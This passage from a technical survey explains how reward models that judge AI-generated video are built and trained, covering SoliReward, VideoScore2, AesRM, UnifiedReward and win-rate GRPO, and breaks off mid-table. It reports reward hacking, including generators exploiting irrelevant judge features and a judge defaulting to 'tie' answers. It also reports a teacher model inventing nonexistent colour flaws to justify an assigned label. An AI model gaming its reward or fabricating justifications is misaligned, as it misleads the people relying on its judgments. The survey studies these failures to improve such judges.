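With ties excluded, comparisons helped most with motion, by eight points, and hardly at all with text alignment. Perhaps people can easily rate whether a clip contains what the prompt asked for but struggle to put an absolute number on how natural a movement looks.

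The version with ties uses these probabilities:

P(A) = exp(rA)/(exp(rA) + k·exp(rB))

P(B) = exp(rB)/(exp(rB) + k·exp(rA))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

The constant k sets how much probability the formula gives to a tie. At k = 1 that probability is zero, and the formula reduces to the plain Bradley-Terry model. Liu and colleagues chose k = 5 by experiment. If clip A scores 1 and clip B scores 0, the probability that A wins is 2.72/(2.72 + 5), or about 35%. The probability that B wins is 1/(1 + 13.59), or about 7%, which leaves 58% for a tie. If the scores are equal, each clip has a 17% chance of winning and a tie has 67%. The higher-scoring clip is more likely to win than to tie only when the scores differ by more than about 1.5.

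When two clips' scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring clip wins 73% of verdicts in the plain model. In this model, with k = 5, it wins 84% of the verdicts that aren't ties. Scores from judges trained with different losses therefore can't be compared directly.

Training on a tied pair pushes its two scores together. The loss on a tie is 0.41 when the scores are equal, 0.55 when they differ by 1 and 1.66 when they differ by 3. The plain model, which doesn't learn from ties, often gave tied clips in the validation data clearly different scores. The model trained with ties gave most tied clips nearly equal scores and still kept large gaps for clear wins. This matters in post-training because any score gap between two equally good clips rewards a difference that doesn't improve quality.

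The table supports the change for two of the three dimensions. With ties included, accuracy rose by eight points for visual quality and five for motion, but barely changed for text alignment or overall. The plain judge's accuracy on motion was 59.4%, barely above the 59.1% that random scores got on the same test. Most motion labels in the benchmark are ties, so predicting a tie every time does about as well.

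### SoliReward: pass or fail

VideoReward depends on people choosing between two clips made for the same prompt. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a poor way to collect preferences. When the clips are close in quality, annotators have to guess, and a tie option doesn't solve the problem because nobody can say exactly how close two clips must be to count as a tie. Five-point ratings have the same weakness at the boundary between, say, 3 and 4.

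Annotators watch one video at a time and mark whether it passes or fails on each of three dimensions: physical plausibility, subject deformity (such as a melting face or an extra limb) and semantic alignment with the prompt. A clip in which a ball slides through a dog's muzzle would fail on physical plausibility. Annotators labelled 250,000 in-house videos for training and another 50,000 from newer generators, including Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0, for testing.

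Five annotators tried both methods on a subset of the data. They agreed 77% of the time on single videos and 55% on comparisons. Chance agreement is higher when there are only two possible answers, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, is still higher for single videos (0.49 versus 0.35). Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same as kappa, so even the better method falls well short of the usual 0.667 minimum. Judging single videos is also easier, and it doesn't show which of two passing clips is better, information that best-of-N selection and post-training both require.

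To train on these labels, Lian and colleagues treat every pass as better than every fail, even when the prompts differ, so a good clip of a dog can rank above a bad clip of a chef. They sampled 350,000 pass-fail pairs and 150,000 pairs of passes, which count as ties. Pairing across prompts lets them use prompts that have only one video, but it didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate. On the newer generators, the judge's accuracy for plausibility and deformity combined was 79.5%, compared with 79.2% when it was trained on same-prompt pairs. For semantic alignment, the figures were 60.3% and 59.3%.

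The large number of pairs can also mislead, because a thousand passes and a thousand fails make a million pairs from only two thousand human judgments. Pairing videos across prompts might even teach the judge to favour easy subjects. Videos of quiet landscapes probably pass on plausibility more often than videos of gymnasts, so favouring them could improve the judge's training score. That would be useless in post-training, which compares clips for the same prompt.

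SoliReward's loss treats the two kinds of pair differently:

L = −μ log σ(Δ) − (1 − μ) log σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the first clip's score minus the second's, and σ is the function that turns a score gap into a Bradley-Terry probability. For a pair with one pass and one fail, μ = 1 and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For a pair with two passes, μ = 0.5 and the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. It is 0.69 with no gap, 0.81 with a gap of 1 and 1.55 with a gap of 3. Lian and colleagues leave out pairs with two fails because one clip may be much worse than the other. They also warn against treating two passes as a tie on any dimension where one passing clip can still be clearly better than another.

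The ties are meant to limit reward hacking. Pass-fail pairs alone don't constrain how far apart passing clips can score. The judge might give some of them very high scores for an irrelevant feature, such as a certain kind of lighting, and a generator post-trained with that judge would then learn to produce that feature.

The benefit depends on the group of clips, because GRPO normalises scores within each group. Suppose two clips fail and two pass, with scores of 0, 0, 3 and 6. The top clip's advantage, its score after normalisation, is 1.51. Moving the passing scores closer together, to 3 and 3.2, cuts it to 1.06. But if all four clips pass, the top clip's advantage is 1.73 whether the scores are 3, 3, 3 and 6 or 3, 3, 3 and 3.2, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the gap that the loss had removed. The protection should therefore weaken as the generator improves and most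 of its clips pass.

SoliReward also reads its score differently. A vision-language model processes its input in layers, each of which produces a vector for every token. VideoReward uses only the last layer, while SoliReward's output module draws on several:

1. A learned query vector takes a weighted average of the vectors in an early layer, with more weight on those that match it best.
2. The result becomes the query for the next chosen layer, and this repeats up the stack.
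3. A second learned query reads the last layer directly.
4. The module adds the two results, and a small network turns the sum into one score.

The idea is to combine fine visual detail with the more abstract information in later layers. Each judge scores only one dimension.

Lian and colleagues compared this module with three simpler ones: marker tokens like VideoReward's, a linear layer on the last token, and the probability of the word "yes". For plausibility and deformity on newer generators, the new module reached 80.1% accuracy, against 73.6% for marker tokens and about 78.5% for the other two. For semantic alignment, those two fell to about 32% because they gave many clips identical scores, which counted as errors. Marker tokens avoided this problem and reached 58.4%, close to the new module's 60.3%.

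That last gap is too small to rely on. Elsewhere, Lian and colleagues report 63.5% for what appears to be the same eight-billion-parameter judge. The module's advantage also varies with the base model. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the "yes" probability was slightly more accurate than the module for plausibility and deformity on held-out in-house videos, but it failed on newer generators. Accuracy on newer generators rose from 77.7% at one billion parameters to 81.4% at eight billion, then only to 81.7% at fourteen billion.

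One test for reward hacking used GRPO to train the generator HunyuanVideo against different judges. It then measured human fidelity (anatomy, clothing and identity) with VBench 2.0 and motion with VideoReward.

| Reward in training | Judge accuracy | Human fidelity | VideoReward motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No post-training | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| VideoReward motion score | – | 0.870 | 0.16 |
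| SoliReward, Bradley-Terry | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| SoliReward, Bradley-Terry with all ties | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| SoliReward, ties between passes only | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus a pass-or-fail classification loss | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.12 |

The last two judges are equally accurate, but training with them produced different generators. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the classification loss, which they say pushes scores towards two values and leaves less detail for ranking good clips. Smaller gaps between scores can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. The loss may also have changed the order or relative spacing of scores for clips of similar quality.

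The results are encouraging but only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because both measures are automatic and Lian and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained videos. Most of the gain from ties between passes came from the consistency of a person's identity, which rose from 0.786 to 0.860, while anatomy hardly changed. Oddly, training on SoliReward raised VideoReward's motion score more than training on that score itself did. The comparison run may have been poorly tuned.

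### VisionReward: a weighted checklist

None of these scores comes with a reason. VisionReward, a judge from 2024, gets its score from a checklist instead. Its base model, with 12 billion parameters, answers 64 yes-or-no questions about a video. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, and the final score is a weighted combination:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄

The judge's developers fit the weights to human preferences with a Bradley-Terry loss. When two clips get the same answer to a question, that question doesn't affect the difference between their scores.

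Suppose three of the questions ask whether the picture is sharp, whether the subject moves naturally and whether objects stay solid, with weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Clip A gets a yes only for sharpness and scores 0.8. Clip B gets the other two and scores 2.2. Anyone who disagrees with a score can trace it to a particular answer or weight.

Simple questions also produce consistent labels. Lian and colleagues report that annotators agreed about 89% of the time. However, two clips with the same answers to all 64 questions get the same score, even if one is plainly better, and a fixed list can't cover details that appear only in one prompt. Liu and colleagues measured VisionReward's overall accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench at 67.6% with ties excluded, six points below VideoReward's.

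### VideoScore2: writing the reasons first

*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to write an assessment of a video and then score it from 1 to 5 on visual quality, text alignment and physical consistency. Its dataset has 27,168 videos from more than twenty generators. Fifteen annotators scored each dimension and added short comments such as "low resolution, brightness is unstable".

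Claude 4 Sonnet, a vision-language model, expanded the comments into full rationales. It was given the frames and comments but not the human scores, and it produced its own scores. When the two scores were within a point of each other, He and colleagues kept the human one. They averaged scores that differed by two points and reran the model when the difference was three or more. In a sample of 14,853 scores, the two matched exactly 32% of the time and differed by two points 14% of the time, so a fair number of the "human" scores in the training data are averages that include Claude's score.

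A second model then edited the rationales to fit the final scores, for example by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". VideoScore2 therefore learns to write reasons before scores from examples in which some of the wording was changed after the scores were set, so a convincing rationale doesn't prove that the judge reached its score that way.

He and colleagues first trained the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to imitate the rationales and scores. They then trained the resulting judge with GRPO, having it write eight assessments of each video. An assessment earned a reward of 1 if all three scores were exact. Each score that was off by one point lowered the reward by 0.3, and any larger miss reduced it to zero. The judge's performance on their own benchmark peaked at about 300 steps and then fell.

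Whole-number scores cause many ties, so He and colleagues use the model's confidence to get decimals. As written, their formula multiplies the most likely score by its probability. A clip rated 4 with 60% confidence gets 2.4, while one rated 3 with 90% confidence gets 2.7, so a higher-rated clip can end up with a lower final score. A probability-weighted average of all five possible scores would avoid this. Even so, the decimals raised accuracy on one set of pairs, T2VQA-DB, from 30.2% to 50.6%.

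Written reasoning seems to have helped the judge place a video on a five-point scale, but not tell two videos apart. In ablations of the imitation stage, a version trained with rationales matched human scores exactly 39.8% of the time on He and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 32.2% for a version trained on scores alone. The version without rationales did better on pairs, by 54.7% to 50.8% on VideoGen-RewardBench and by 58.6% to 52.4% on T2VQA-DB. The finished VideoScore2 reached 51.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench, while VideoReward, which doesn't write rationales, reached 59.7% in the same test.

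### DeScore: separating the reasons from the score

*Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to making the score part of the text. When a model learns to imitate a written score, answering 4 when the label is 5 is penalized about as much as answering 1. GRPO adds a second problem because it gives the whole text one reward. If the score is wrong, that reward doesn't show whether the reasoning was bad or the judge reasoned well and then wrote the wrong number. VideoScore2's partial credit eases the first problem but not the second.

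The DeScore judge first generates its reasoning as text. A learned token follows, and a small layer converts the model's hidden state at that token into a score, much as in VideoReward. This makes it possible to train the score directly with a Bradley-Terry objective.

DeScore uses Qwen3-VL-8B and 22,000 human-labelled pairs, far fewer than VideoReward's 182,000. The labels cover only how well a clip matches its prompt in objects, movement, setting, style and camera motion. DeScore is also trained on example reasoning written by two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wang and colleagues kept only the examples that agreed with the human preference.

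In the first stage, the judge learns to score clips from the video, the prompt and the prepared reasoning. Wang and colleagues delete the reasoning from some examples so that the scoring layer can't rely on it alone. In the second stage, the judge writes its own reasoning. GRPO rewards the text for its format, its length and the accuracy of its scores on the five aspects, while a Bradley-Terry loss continues to train the final score.

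The table shows accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench with ties excluded. The baseline figures match VideoReward's text-alignment results, so the test appears to cover only that dimension.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First stage, no reasoning | 58.9% |
| First stage, with reasoning | 65.4% |
| First stage, with reasoning sometimes deleted | 67.2% |
| Both stages, GRPO only | 64.8% |
| Reasoning and score both written as text | 71.2% |
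| Both stages, full DeScore | 76.8% |

Reasoning helped here, even on pairs, but separating the score helped only when the second stage also used the Bradley-Terry loss, which kept the scoring layer aligned with the changing reasoning. With GRPO alone in that stage, accuracy on this benchmark ended below its first-stage level and below that of the version that writes its score as text.

VideoReward scores 72.2% on the same test, 4.6 points below DeScore. But DeScore is four times as large and also learned from Gemini's explanations, so it is hard to attribute its lead to the design alone. The version that scores 58.9% is not a fair stand-in for judges without reasoning either, because it had only the first stage of training.

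DeScore also takes a lot of compute to run. Its length reward reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens, and although Wang and colleagues say it discourages excessive length, their formula never penalises longer text. If the judge generates about 2,000 tokens per clip, a GRPO group of eight needs 16,000 tokens of reasoning for every prompt. VideoReward scores each clip in one pass without generating any text.

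### FIRM-Video: checking before scoring

A judge can write a fluent rationale that praises the beach and the light but doesn't mention that the dog never jumped. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *FIRM-Video* by creating training examples from explicit checks.

To score instruction following, a language model breaks the prompt into yes-or-no questions and rates the importance of each from 1 to 5. A vision-language model then answers them, giving brief evidence from the frames. The score is the share of questions answered yes, weighted by importance and converted to a five-point rating. Suppose "is there a brown dog?", "does it leap?" and "does it catch a red ball?" each have importance 5, and "is it on a beach?" has importance 3. A clip that shows a brown dog on a beach, but no leap or catch, gets 8 of 18 points, or 44%, before conversion. A clip that meets all four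 requirements gets 100%.

To check whether the scene makes sense, a model first lists the objects and actions in the video without seeing the prompt, so it doesn't overlook things the prompt didn't ask for. Another model writes questions about each one, using the prompt only to recognise when fantasy is intended. Zhang and colleagues average the answers for each object or action before combining the averages, so a crowded scene doesn't lose points for having more to check. For picture quality, the judge uses a standard list of defects.

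For instruction following and scene coherence, a language model writes the explanation after the score is fixed and can't change the score. This pipeline is too slow to run on every video, so Zhang and colleagues used it to produce 88,044 examples from 29,348 videos and trained an eight-billion-parameter judge on them. On 250 videos rated by experts, the judge's average error was 0.78 points on the five-point scale, close to the full pipeline's 0.73 and well below the 1.33 of the same base model before training.

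The smaller judge has learned to write assessments like those based on a checklist, but it doesn't build or answer one when it scores a new video, so its explanations don't come with the same guarantee. *RewardVerse* also uses written rubrics to define what its judge should assess.

### Judges that read the generator's own states

All the judges so far need a finished, decoded video. But the generator has already learned to interpret partly finished, noisy videos, and a judge can reuse that knowledge.

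Liu and colleagues built an early version alongside VideoReward. They trained the first few layers of their generator to score compressed video. For each labelled pair, they added identical noise to both clips and assumed the preferred clip was still better. This assumption is reasonable at low noise levels, but near t = 1 both clips are almost pure noise and little evidence remains of which was better.

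They used this judge to steer the generator during sampling, adjusting each step to raise the score. Steering with VideoReward would require working backwards through the whole video decoder, which takes a lot of computation. When they steered for motion alone, VideoReward scored the steered video higher on motion than the unsteered one 74.6% of the time. With a judge trained only on clean video, the figure was 38.6%, worse than no steering, so the judge had to be trained on noisy video.

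The choice of dimensions mattered just as much. Steering equally for visual and motion quality while ignoring text alignment produced videos that won 86% of comparisons on visual quality and 93% on motion, but only 27% on text alignment.

A pointwise judge can also save computation by rejecting bad clips early. Suppose a generator makes eight clips in 16 steps each, or 128 steps in total. If the judge keeps only the best two after four steps, the total falls to 8 × 4 + 2 × 12 = 56 steps. This works only if early scores predict final quality, but some details, such as whether a dog catches a ball, may not be settled after four steps.

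*GenRM-Flow*, the source of the motion-only pairs, uses the same approach. This ties a judge to one generator's internal states, so a new generator may need a new judge. A judge built on a generator's early layers may also fail to detect errors that the generator doesn't represent as unusual, such as a ball passing through a muzzle.

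## How is a judge built that compares two videos?

A pairwise judge usually outputs its verdict as text, so it needs no added layer to produce a score. Han and colleagues built AesRM, their judge of cinematic quality, this way from the vision-language model InternVL 3.5. AesRM's input contains the two clips, labelled "Video A" and "Video B", their shared prompt, and definitions of the 15 criteria that the art experts used.

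AesRM has two versions. AesRM-Base writes one sentence stating which clip is better, or that they are comparable, on visual aesthetics, visual fidelity and visual plausibility. AesRM-CoT ("CoT" is short for "chain of thought") first works through the 15 criteria, then writes the same kind of sentence. Both go through three stages of training.

### Stage one: recognising basic visual concepts

To check whether a clip has the low-angle shot specified in the prompt, a judge must be able to recognise a low-angle shot. InternVL 3.5 was poor at this kind of task. It correctly named the composition of an image, such as centred, symmetrical or diagonal, only about 20% of the time. The training prompt lists 13 options for composition, so random guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

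Han and colleagues collected about 15,000 images and had experts label each one for 16 basic concepts. These include properties of light and colour, such as the light's source and direction, exposure and saturation, as well as camera choices such as shot size, focal length and angle. The model learned to output all 16 labels for an image, and its accuracy on concepts such as saturation and composition rose by 27–39%. Because the images are still, this stage can't teach the model to judge whether a dog's leap obeys gravity.

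### Stage two: learning to compare

In the second stage, the model learns to compare clips by imitating examples. The experts' labels are enough to train AesRM-Base, but AesRM-CoT also needs written reasoning on every criterion. The experts gave only a brief reason for each pair, such as "noticeable overexposure in Video B".

The full reasoning has four lines per criterion: what the prompt requires, whether clip A meets it, whether clip B meets it, and a score. The score is 1 if A is better, −1 if B is better, and 0 if they are similar or the criterion doesn't apply. The verdict for each dimension depends on the sum of its scores. For the two dog clips, the visual fidelity scores might include −1 for object interaction, because the ball slides through the muzzle in clip A, and +1 for sharpness. If physics and structural stability both score 0, the sum is 0 and the clips tie on visual fidelity.

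However, the judge's instructions also include a rule that a severe fault, such as one object passing through another, should decide the dimension by itself, which means clip B wins on fidelity. In the third stage, the judge earns a reward only when its verdict agrees with the sum, so it would earn no reward here if it followed the severe-fault rule.

### A teacher that invented flaws

To get the longer reasoning, Han and colleagues gave a teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, each pair of videos with the experts' label and brief reason. Gemini expanded these into an explanation covering all 15 criteria. Supplying the label keeps the conclusion in line with the experts, but Gemini has to justify a conclusion it didn't reach itself. In one case, the experts had marked a video down for colour, and Gemini described severe colour artifacts in a video that looked normal. A judge that imitates such explanations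 may learn to report flaws that aren't there.

To reduce this problem, Han and colleagues sampled four explanations for each pair and assembled a new one from their parts. For each criterion, they chose one of the four passages, subject to two requirements:

- The chosen passages should agree as closely as possible with the other samples. A separate language model converts each passage into a vector that represents its meaning, and passages with similar vectors count as consistent.
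- The scores in the chosen passages must add up to the experts' verdict on each dimension.

Suppose three passages call clip A's colours slightly dull and the fourth describes blocks of false colour. The method would normally drop the fourth as an outlier. Choosing one of four passages for each of 15 criteria gives about a billion combinations. The criteria are split into three dimensions of six, four and five, and searching each dimension separately leaves 4⁶ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 5,376 combinations to check.

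This method works best against invented flaws that appear in only one sample. All four explanations start from the same label and reason, so they could all contain the same invented flaw. The second requirement can also force the method to keep an outlier if no other passage gives the right total. Han and colleagues support the method with the trained judge's accuracy, but a count of invented flaws before and after would be stronger evidence.

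### Stage three: rewards for the judge

In the third stage, Han and colleagues train the judge with GRPO on 16,566 pairs, much as He and colleagues trained VideoScore2. The judge generates several answers for each pair, and each answer receives its own reward.

AesRM-Base earns most of its reward for matching the experts' labels. Visual plausibility, the dimension on which the model is weakest, has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for aesthetics and 0.2 for fidelity. The model also earns a small reward for using the required format. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, checks the format and extracts the three verdicts.

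AesRM-CoT has two further rewards. The first is for agreement among its criterion scores, summaries and final verdicts. The second is for reasoning on each criterion that resembles Gemini's in meaning and wording, and it normally counts only criteria that both models score the same. The second reward gives more detailed feedback than marking a verdict right or wrong, but it also rewards the judge for repeating Gemini's phrasing and any remaining mistakes.

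Training also led to a form of reward hacking. Because 78% of the plausibility labels were ties, AesRM-CoT tended to answer 0 (a tie) on that dimension, even after noting that one clip had richer detail. Han and colleagues changed the reward for cases where Gemini scored a criterion 1 or −1. In those cases, the judge still got full credit for choosing the same clip as Gemini, but it got half credit for choosing the other clip and none for answering 0. This improved plausibility accuracy on pairs that had a winner, but it could also encourage the judge to guess a winner when it has little evidence.

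### What the stages and explanations added

The table shows how often each version agreed with the experts' overall preference on AesVideo-Bench, the test set from the same experts. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training | AesRM-Base | AesRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 3.5 before training | 59.67% | 59.67% |
| Comparison training and GRPO | 66.61% | 65.51% |
| With consistent explanations | – | 66.61% |
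| With the reward for matching Gemini's reasoning | – | 66.99% |
| With basic concepts taught first | 68.86% | 69.41% |

With single-sample explanations, the reasoning version reached 65.51% accuracy, compared with 66.61% for the verdict-only version. With consistent explanations, it matched the verdict-only version. Han and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge is highly sensitive to the quality of the reasoning it imitates, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The benchmark has 2,639 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the initial gap is only 29 pairs. The finished reasoning judge's lead of 0.55 points is about 15 pairs.

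Teaching the basic concepts first has better support, since it added more than two points to both versions. But AesRM-CoT's average accuracy on the three separate dimensions fell from 65.39% to 64.88%.

Accuracy also differs widely between dimensions, which the overall figures don't show. Training raised accuracy on visual fidelity from 58% to about 85% in both versions. On visual plausibility, InternVL 3.5 scored 42.7% before training, and the trained judges scored only 46.1% without reasoning (AesRM-Base) and 43.1% with reasoning (AesRM-CoT). If ties are as common in the benchmark as in the GRPO data, a judge that always answered "tie" on plausibility would score 78%. AesRM-Base was correct on all three dimensions for 26.9% of pairs, and AesRM-CoT for 29.8%.

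The reasoning therefore helps people inspect a verdict more than it improves accuracy. For post-training, where a judge may have to compare millions of pairs, AesRM-Base is almost as accurate overall and generates far less text.

### Comparing without special training

The 59.67% in the table's first row comes from a general vision-language model with no preference training. A developer can build such a judge by giving the model instructions and two clips and asking for a verdict. To change the criteria, the developer edits the instructions and doesn't need to collect new labels.

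On AesVideo-Bench, InternVL 3.5, without further training, did better than VideoReward's visual-quality score, which got 52.9%. VideoReward was trained on many more video comparisons, but its annotators followed different guidelines. Putting the benchmark's criteria in the prompt may therefore help more than training on comparisons made under different criteria, although the judges' different base models could also explain the gap.

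Prompting doesn't always work, however. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-OneVision 7B, another general vision-language model, before giving it any preference training. With ties excluded, it did about as well as chance, picking the preferred video in 50.2% of pairs on VideoGen-RewardBench and 51.4% on GenAI-Bench, a set of short clips with votes from the public.

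### UnifiedReward: two modes in one model

Wang and colleagues then trained that model to become UnifiedReward, which can either score one item or compare two, depending on its instructions. In pairwise mode, it receives a caption and two videos and answers in a fixed form such as "video 1 is better than video 2". Training uses the ordinary next-word loss, computed only on the answer. Some training examples include a justification, so the judge can also explain its choice. A direct answer takes about one second, or about three with a brief explanation.

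UnifiedReward's training set has roughly 236,000 examples and covers four tasks: judging generated images, generated videos, answers to questions about images, and answers to questions about videos. Only 10,000 examples, about 4%, are pairs of generated videos. These come from VideoDPO, where an automatic metric chose the better and worse video in each pair, as Han and colleagues explain. UnifiedReward's direct training in comparing generated videos therefore came from another automatic score, though it also learned from human ratings of single videos and human comparisons of images.

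Training on the other tasks seems to have helped. On VideoGen-RewardBench with ties excluded, the judge reached 62.4% accuracy when trained only on generated videos. Adding generated images raised it to 70.7%, and using all four tasks raised it to 79.3%. Training the video-only version for as many steps as the full model added less than a point, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

Adding training data from other tasks can also make a judge less accurate on video. In a separate test on GenAI-Bench, a judge trained on 10,000 examples of each of four tasks was 71.5% accurate on generated videos. Tripling the examples for only the other three tasks lowered accuracy to 69.8%, while tripling the video examples as well raised it to 72.9%.

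The two modes can work together to choose training pairs for DPO. Wang and colleagues had a generator make ten clips for a prompt, then used UnifiedReward to compare them in five separate pairs and score all ten individually. The highest-scoring winner becomes the preferred clip, and the lowest-scoring loser becomes the rejected one. If the judge makes no mistakes, this always finds the best and worst clips, because the best clip wins its comparison and the worst loses, however the clips are paired. This takes 15 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair would take 45.

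In a test with an image generator, training on DPO pairs chosen this way raised the average ImageReward score from 0.84 to 1.09. Pairs chosen with comparisons alone raised it to 1.01, and pairs chosen with single scores alone raised it to 0.94. ImageReward is itself a learned judge, so this doesn't establish that people would prefer the results.

### UnifiedReward-Think: reasoning before the verdict

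In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained UnifiedReward further to create UnifiedReward-Think. To compare two generated videos, the new judge scores each one on aspects such as agreement with the caption, coherence over time and realism, then adds up the scores and picks the video with the higher total. Its training data contained no ties, so it always picks one of the two.

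Its teacher, GPT-4o, had to work out which image was preferred, and Wang and colleagues kept an explanation only if its answer was correct. This should make GPT-4o less likely to invent flaws than it would be under AesRM's method, but it discards the pairs GPT-4o gets wrong, which are probably the harder ones. The first stage used 5,000 image examples. In the next stage, the judge wrote its own reasoning for a much larger set that included videos, and was trained on the attempts that reached the right verdict. Wang and colleagues then used GRPO to train it on the pairs it had got wrong, giving one point for the correct format and one for the correct verdict.

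The table gives accuracy on generated videos with ties excluded.

| Version | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 77.2% | 79.3% |
| After imitating GPT-4o | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| After learning from its own correct answers | 78.9% | 79.7% |
| After GRPO | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| Finished judge, answering without reasoning | 81.6% | 79.9% |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO on verdicts alone | 78.4% | 79.5% |

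The judge's accuracy fell when it was first trained to imitate the teacher, but the later stages raised it above its starting level. Most of the gain on GenAI-Bench remained when the finished judge compared videos without writing out its reasoning. Training with reasoning therefore seems to matter more than writing it out for each new pair.

Wang and colleagues argue that a correct verdict implicitly confirms the reasoning behind it, because the verdict comes from adding up the scores. But Gemini reached the experts' verdict with an explanation that cited nonexistent colour artifacts, and wrong scores can likewise add up to the right winner.

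### Turning verdicts into rewards

GRPO needs a number for each clip, but a pairwise judge returns a verdict for each pair. *Pref-GRPO*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), bridges the gap with win rates. Their method, which they developed for image generators, makes several images for a prompt, compares them with each other and rewards each by the share of comparisons it wins. For a group of G items, the win rate of item i is

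wᵢ = (number of other items that i beats)/(G − 1)

Wang and colleagues used UnifiedReward-Think as the judge and compared images in groups of eight. An image that beats five of the other seven has a win rate of 5/7, or 0.71. GRPO then normalises these win rates within the group, as it would any other score.

Wang and colleagues chose win rates because pointwise judges often give similar images almost identical scores. GRPO's normalisation then magnifies the small differences, as it did with SoliReward's passing clips. Win rates spread more widely between 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues credit this spread with more stable training and less reward hacking.

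GRPO normalises win rates too, so their wider spread can't be the whole explanation. If a judge ranks four clips consistently, their win rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Pointwise scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 give the same advantages. If the four clips are equally good and the judge must always choose, win rates amplify meaningless differences just as much as pointwise scores do. Win rates must therefore help by ordering clips more reliably or by ignoring misleading gaps between scores.

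Win rates can encourage weak clips because they ignore the size of the gaps between scores. If four clips score 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 6.0, pointwise GRPO discourages the first three and strongly encourages the fourth. Win rates give the third clip an advantage of 0.45, so training encourages it even though it scores only 0.2 above the worst.

A judge that outputs a probability can avoid some of these arbitrary wins. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator of driving videos with win rates in groups of 16. Its judge compares crops of the same vehicle, and a crop wins only if the judge's probability that it is better exceeds 85%. At 73%, for example, neither crop wins. A video's reward is the average of these win rates over its vehicles and frames, with more weight on vehicles that fill more of the picture.

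The same judge gives consistent answers when the crops change places. An image network first turns each crop into a vector, and a small second network processes the two vectors in both orders, giving scores s₁₂ and s₂₁. The probability that the first crop is better is

P(1 preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s₁₂ − s₂₁)/2))

If s₁₂ is 3 and s₂₁ is 1, the probability is 73%. Swapping the crops gives 27%, and the two probabilities always add up to 100%. A constant bonus for whichever crop comes first would raise both scores equally and cancel out. This judge takes only still crops as input, so it can't assess movement.

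AesRM isn't guaranteed to prefer the same clip when the order is swapped, so Han and colleagues run it in both orders and combine the results as (s₁ − s₂)/2. Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the clip shown first relative to the other, before and after the swap. If the judge favours whichever clip comes first, both scores are 1 and the combined score is 0.

A pairwise judge can also set the weights in reward-weighted fine-tuning. AesRM does this by comparing the generator's clip with a high-quality reference video. If the reference wins on all three dimensions, its training weight is e³, or about 20, so training concentrates on examples where the generator's clip falls furthest short of the reference. AesRM-CoT instead adds its scores over 15 criteria, so a weight can reach e¹⁵, more than three million, and a few lopsided comparisons could dominate the training.

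### The cost of comparing every pair

Ranking eight clips by comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while a pointwise judge needs eight evaluations. Each comparison involves two videos, so 56 comparisons mean processing 112 videos instead of eight. If each answer takes three seconds, including a brief explanation, 56 comparisons run one after another would take 168 seconds, and eight pointwise evaluations would take 24. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. The difference grows with the number of clips: 16 clips need 120 comparisons, or 240 in both orders, but only 16 pointwise evaluations.

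The judge's design can reduce this computation. In ReinDriveGen, the large image network can process each crop once and reuse its vector in every comparison, so only the small network has to run for each pair. AesRM and UnifiedReward feed both clips into one large model, so each new pair needs another full run. Comparing every clip with one shared reference would take only eight comparisons, but it would reveal little about the order of clips that all beat the reference or all lose to it.

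A judge can also be trained on pairs but score single items afterwards. *Think Before You Score* does this for images. Its judge writes several separate assessments of each image in a labelled pair. An assessment of the better image earns a reward if its score exceeds the worse image's average by a set margin, and an assessment of the worse image earns one if its score falls below the better image's average by that margin. A Bradley-Terry-style reward had pushed scores towards the ends of the scale, because a wider gap always earned more, even when the order was already right. The fixed margin removes that incentive. After training, the judge scores each image on its own, so eight images need only eight evaluations.

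### When preferences form a cycle

Win rates summarise the verdicts well if the judge ranks the clips consistently. In a preference cycle, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If these are the only clips, each has a win rate of 0.5 and the standard deviation is zero, so the group provides no usable training signal.

If a fourth clip, D, loses to all three, then A, B and C each have a win rate of 0.67 and D has 0. Their advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. A three-way tie among A, B and C would give the same advantages, because GRPO uses only relative differences. The cycle therefore hides any real difference between the top three clips.

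One wrong verdict can also affect clips that weren't part of that comparison. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, and the judge gets every comparison right except that it prefers D to A. A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each. The advantages become 1, 1, −1 and −1 instead of the correct 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then encourages B and discourages C too strongly, even though the judge got all of their comparisons right.

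Some cycles come from random errors. If three clips are equally good and the judge picks each winner by chance, the verdicts form a cycle 25% of the time. But cycles can also arise when every verdict on every dimension is correct. AesRM's overall preference adds up three verdicts worth 1, 0 or −1, so suppose it ranks three clips like this:

| Rank | Aesthetics | Fidelity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
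| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
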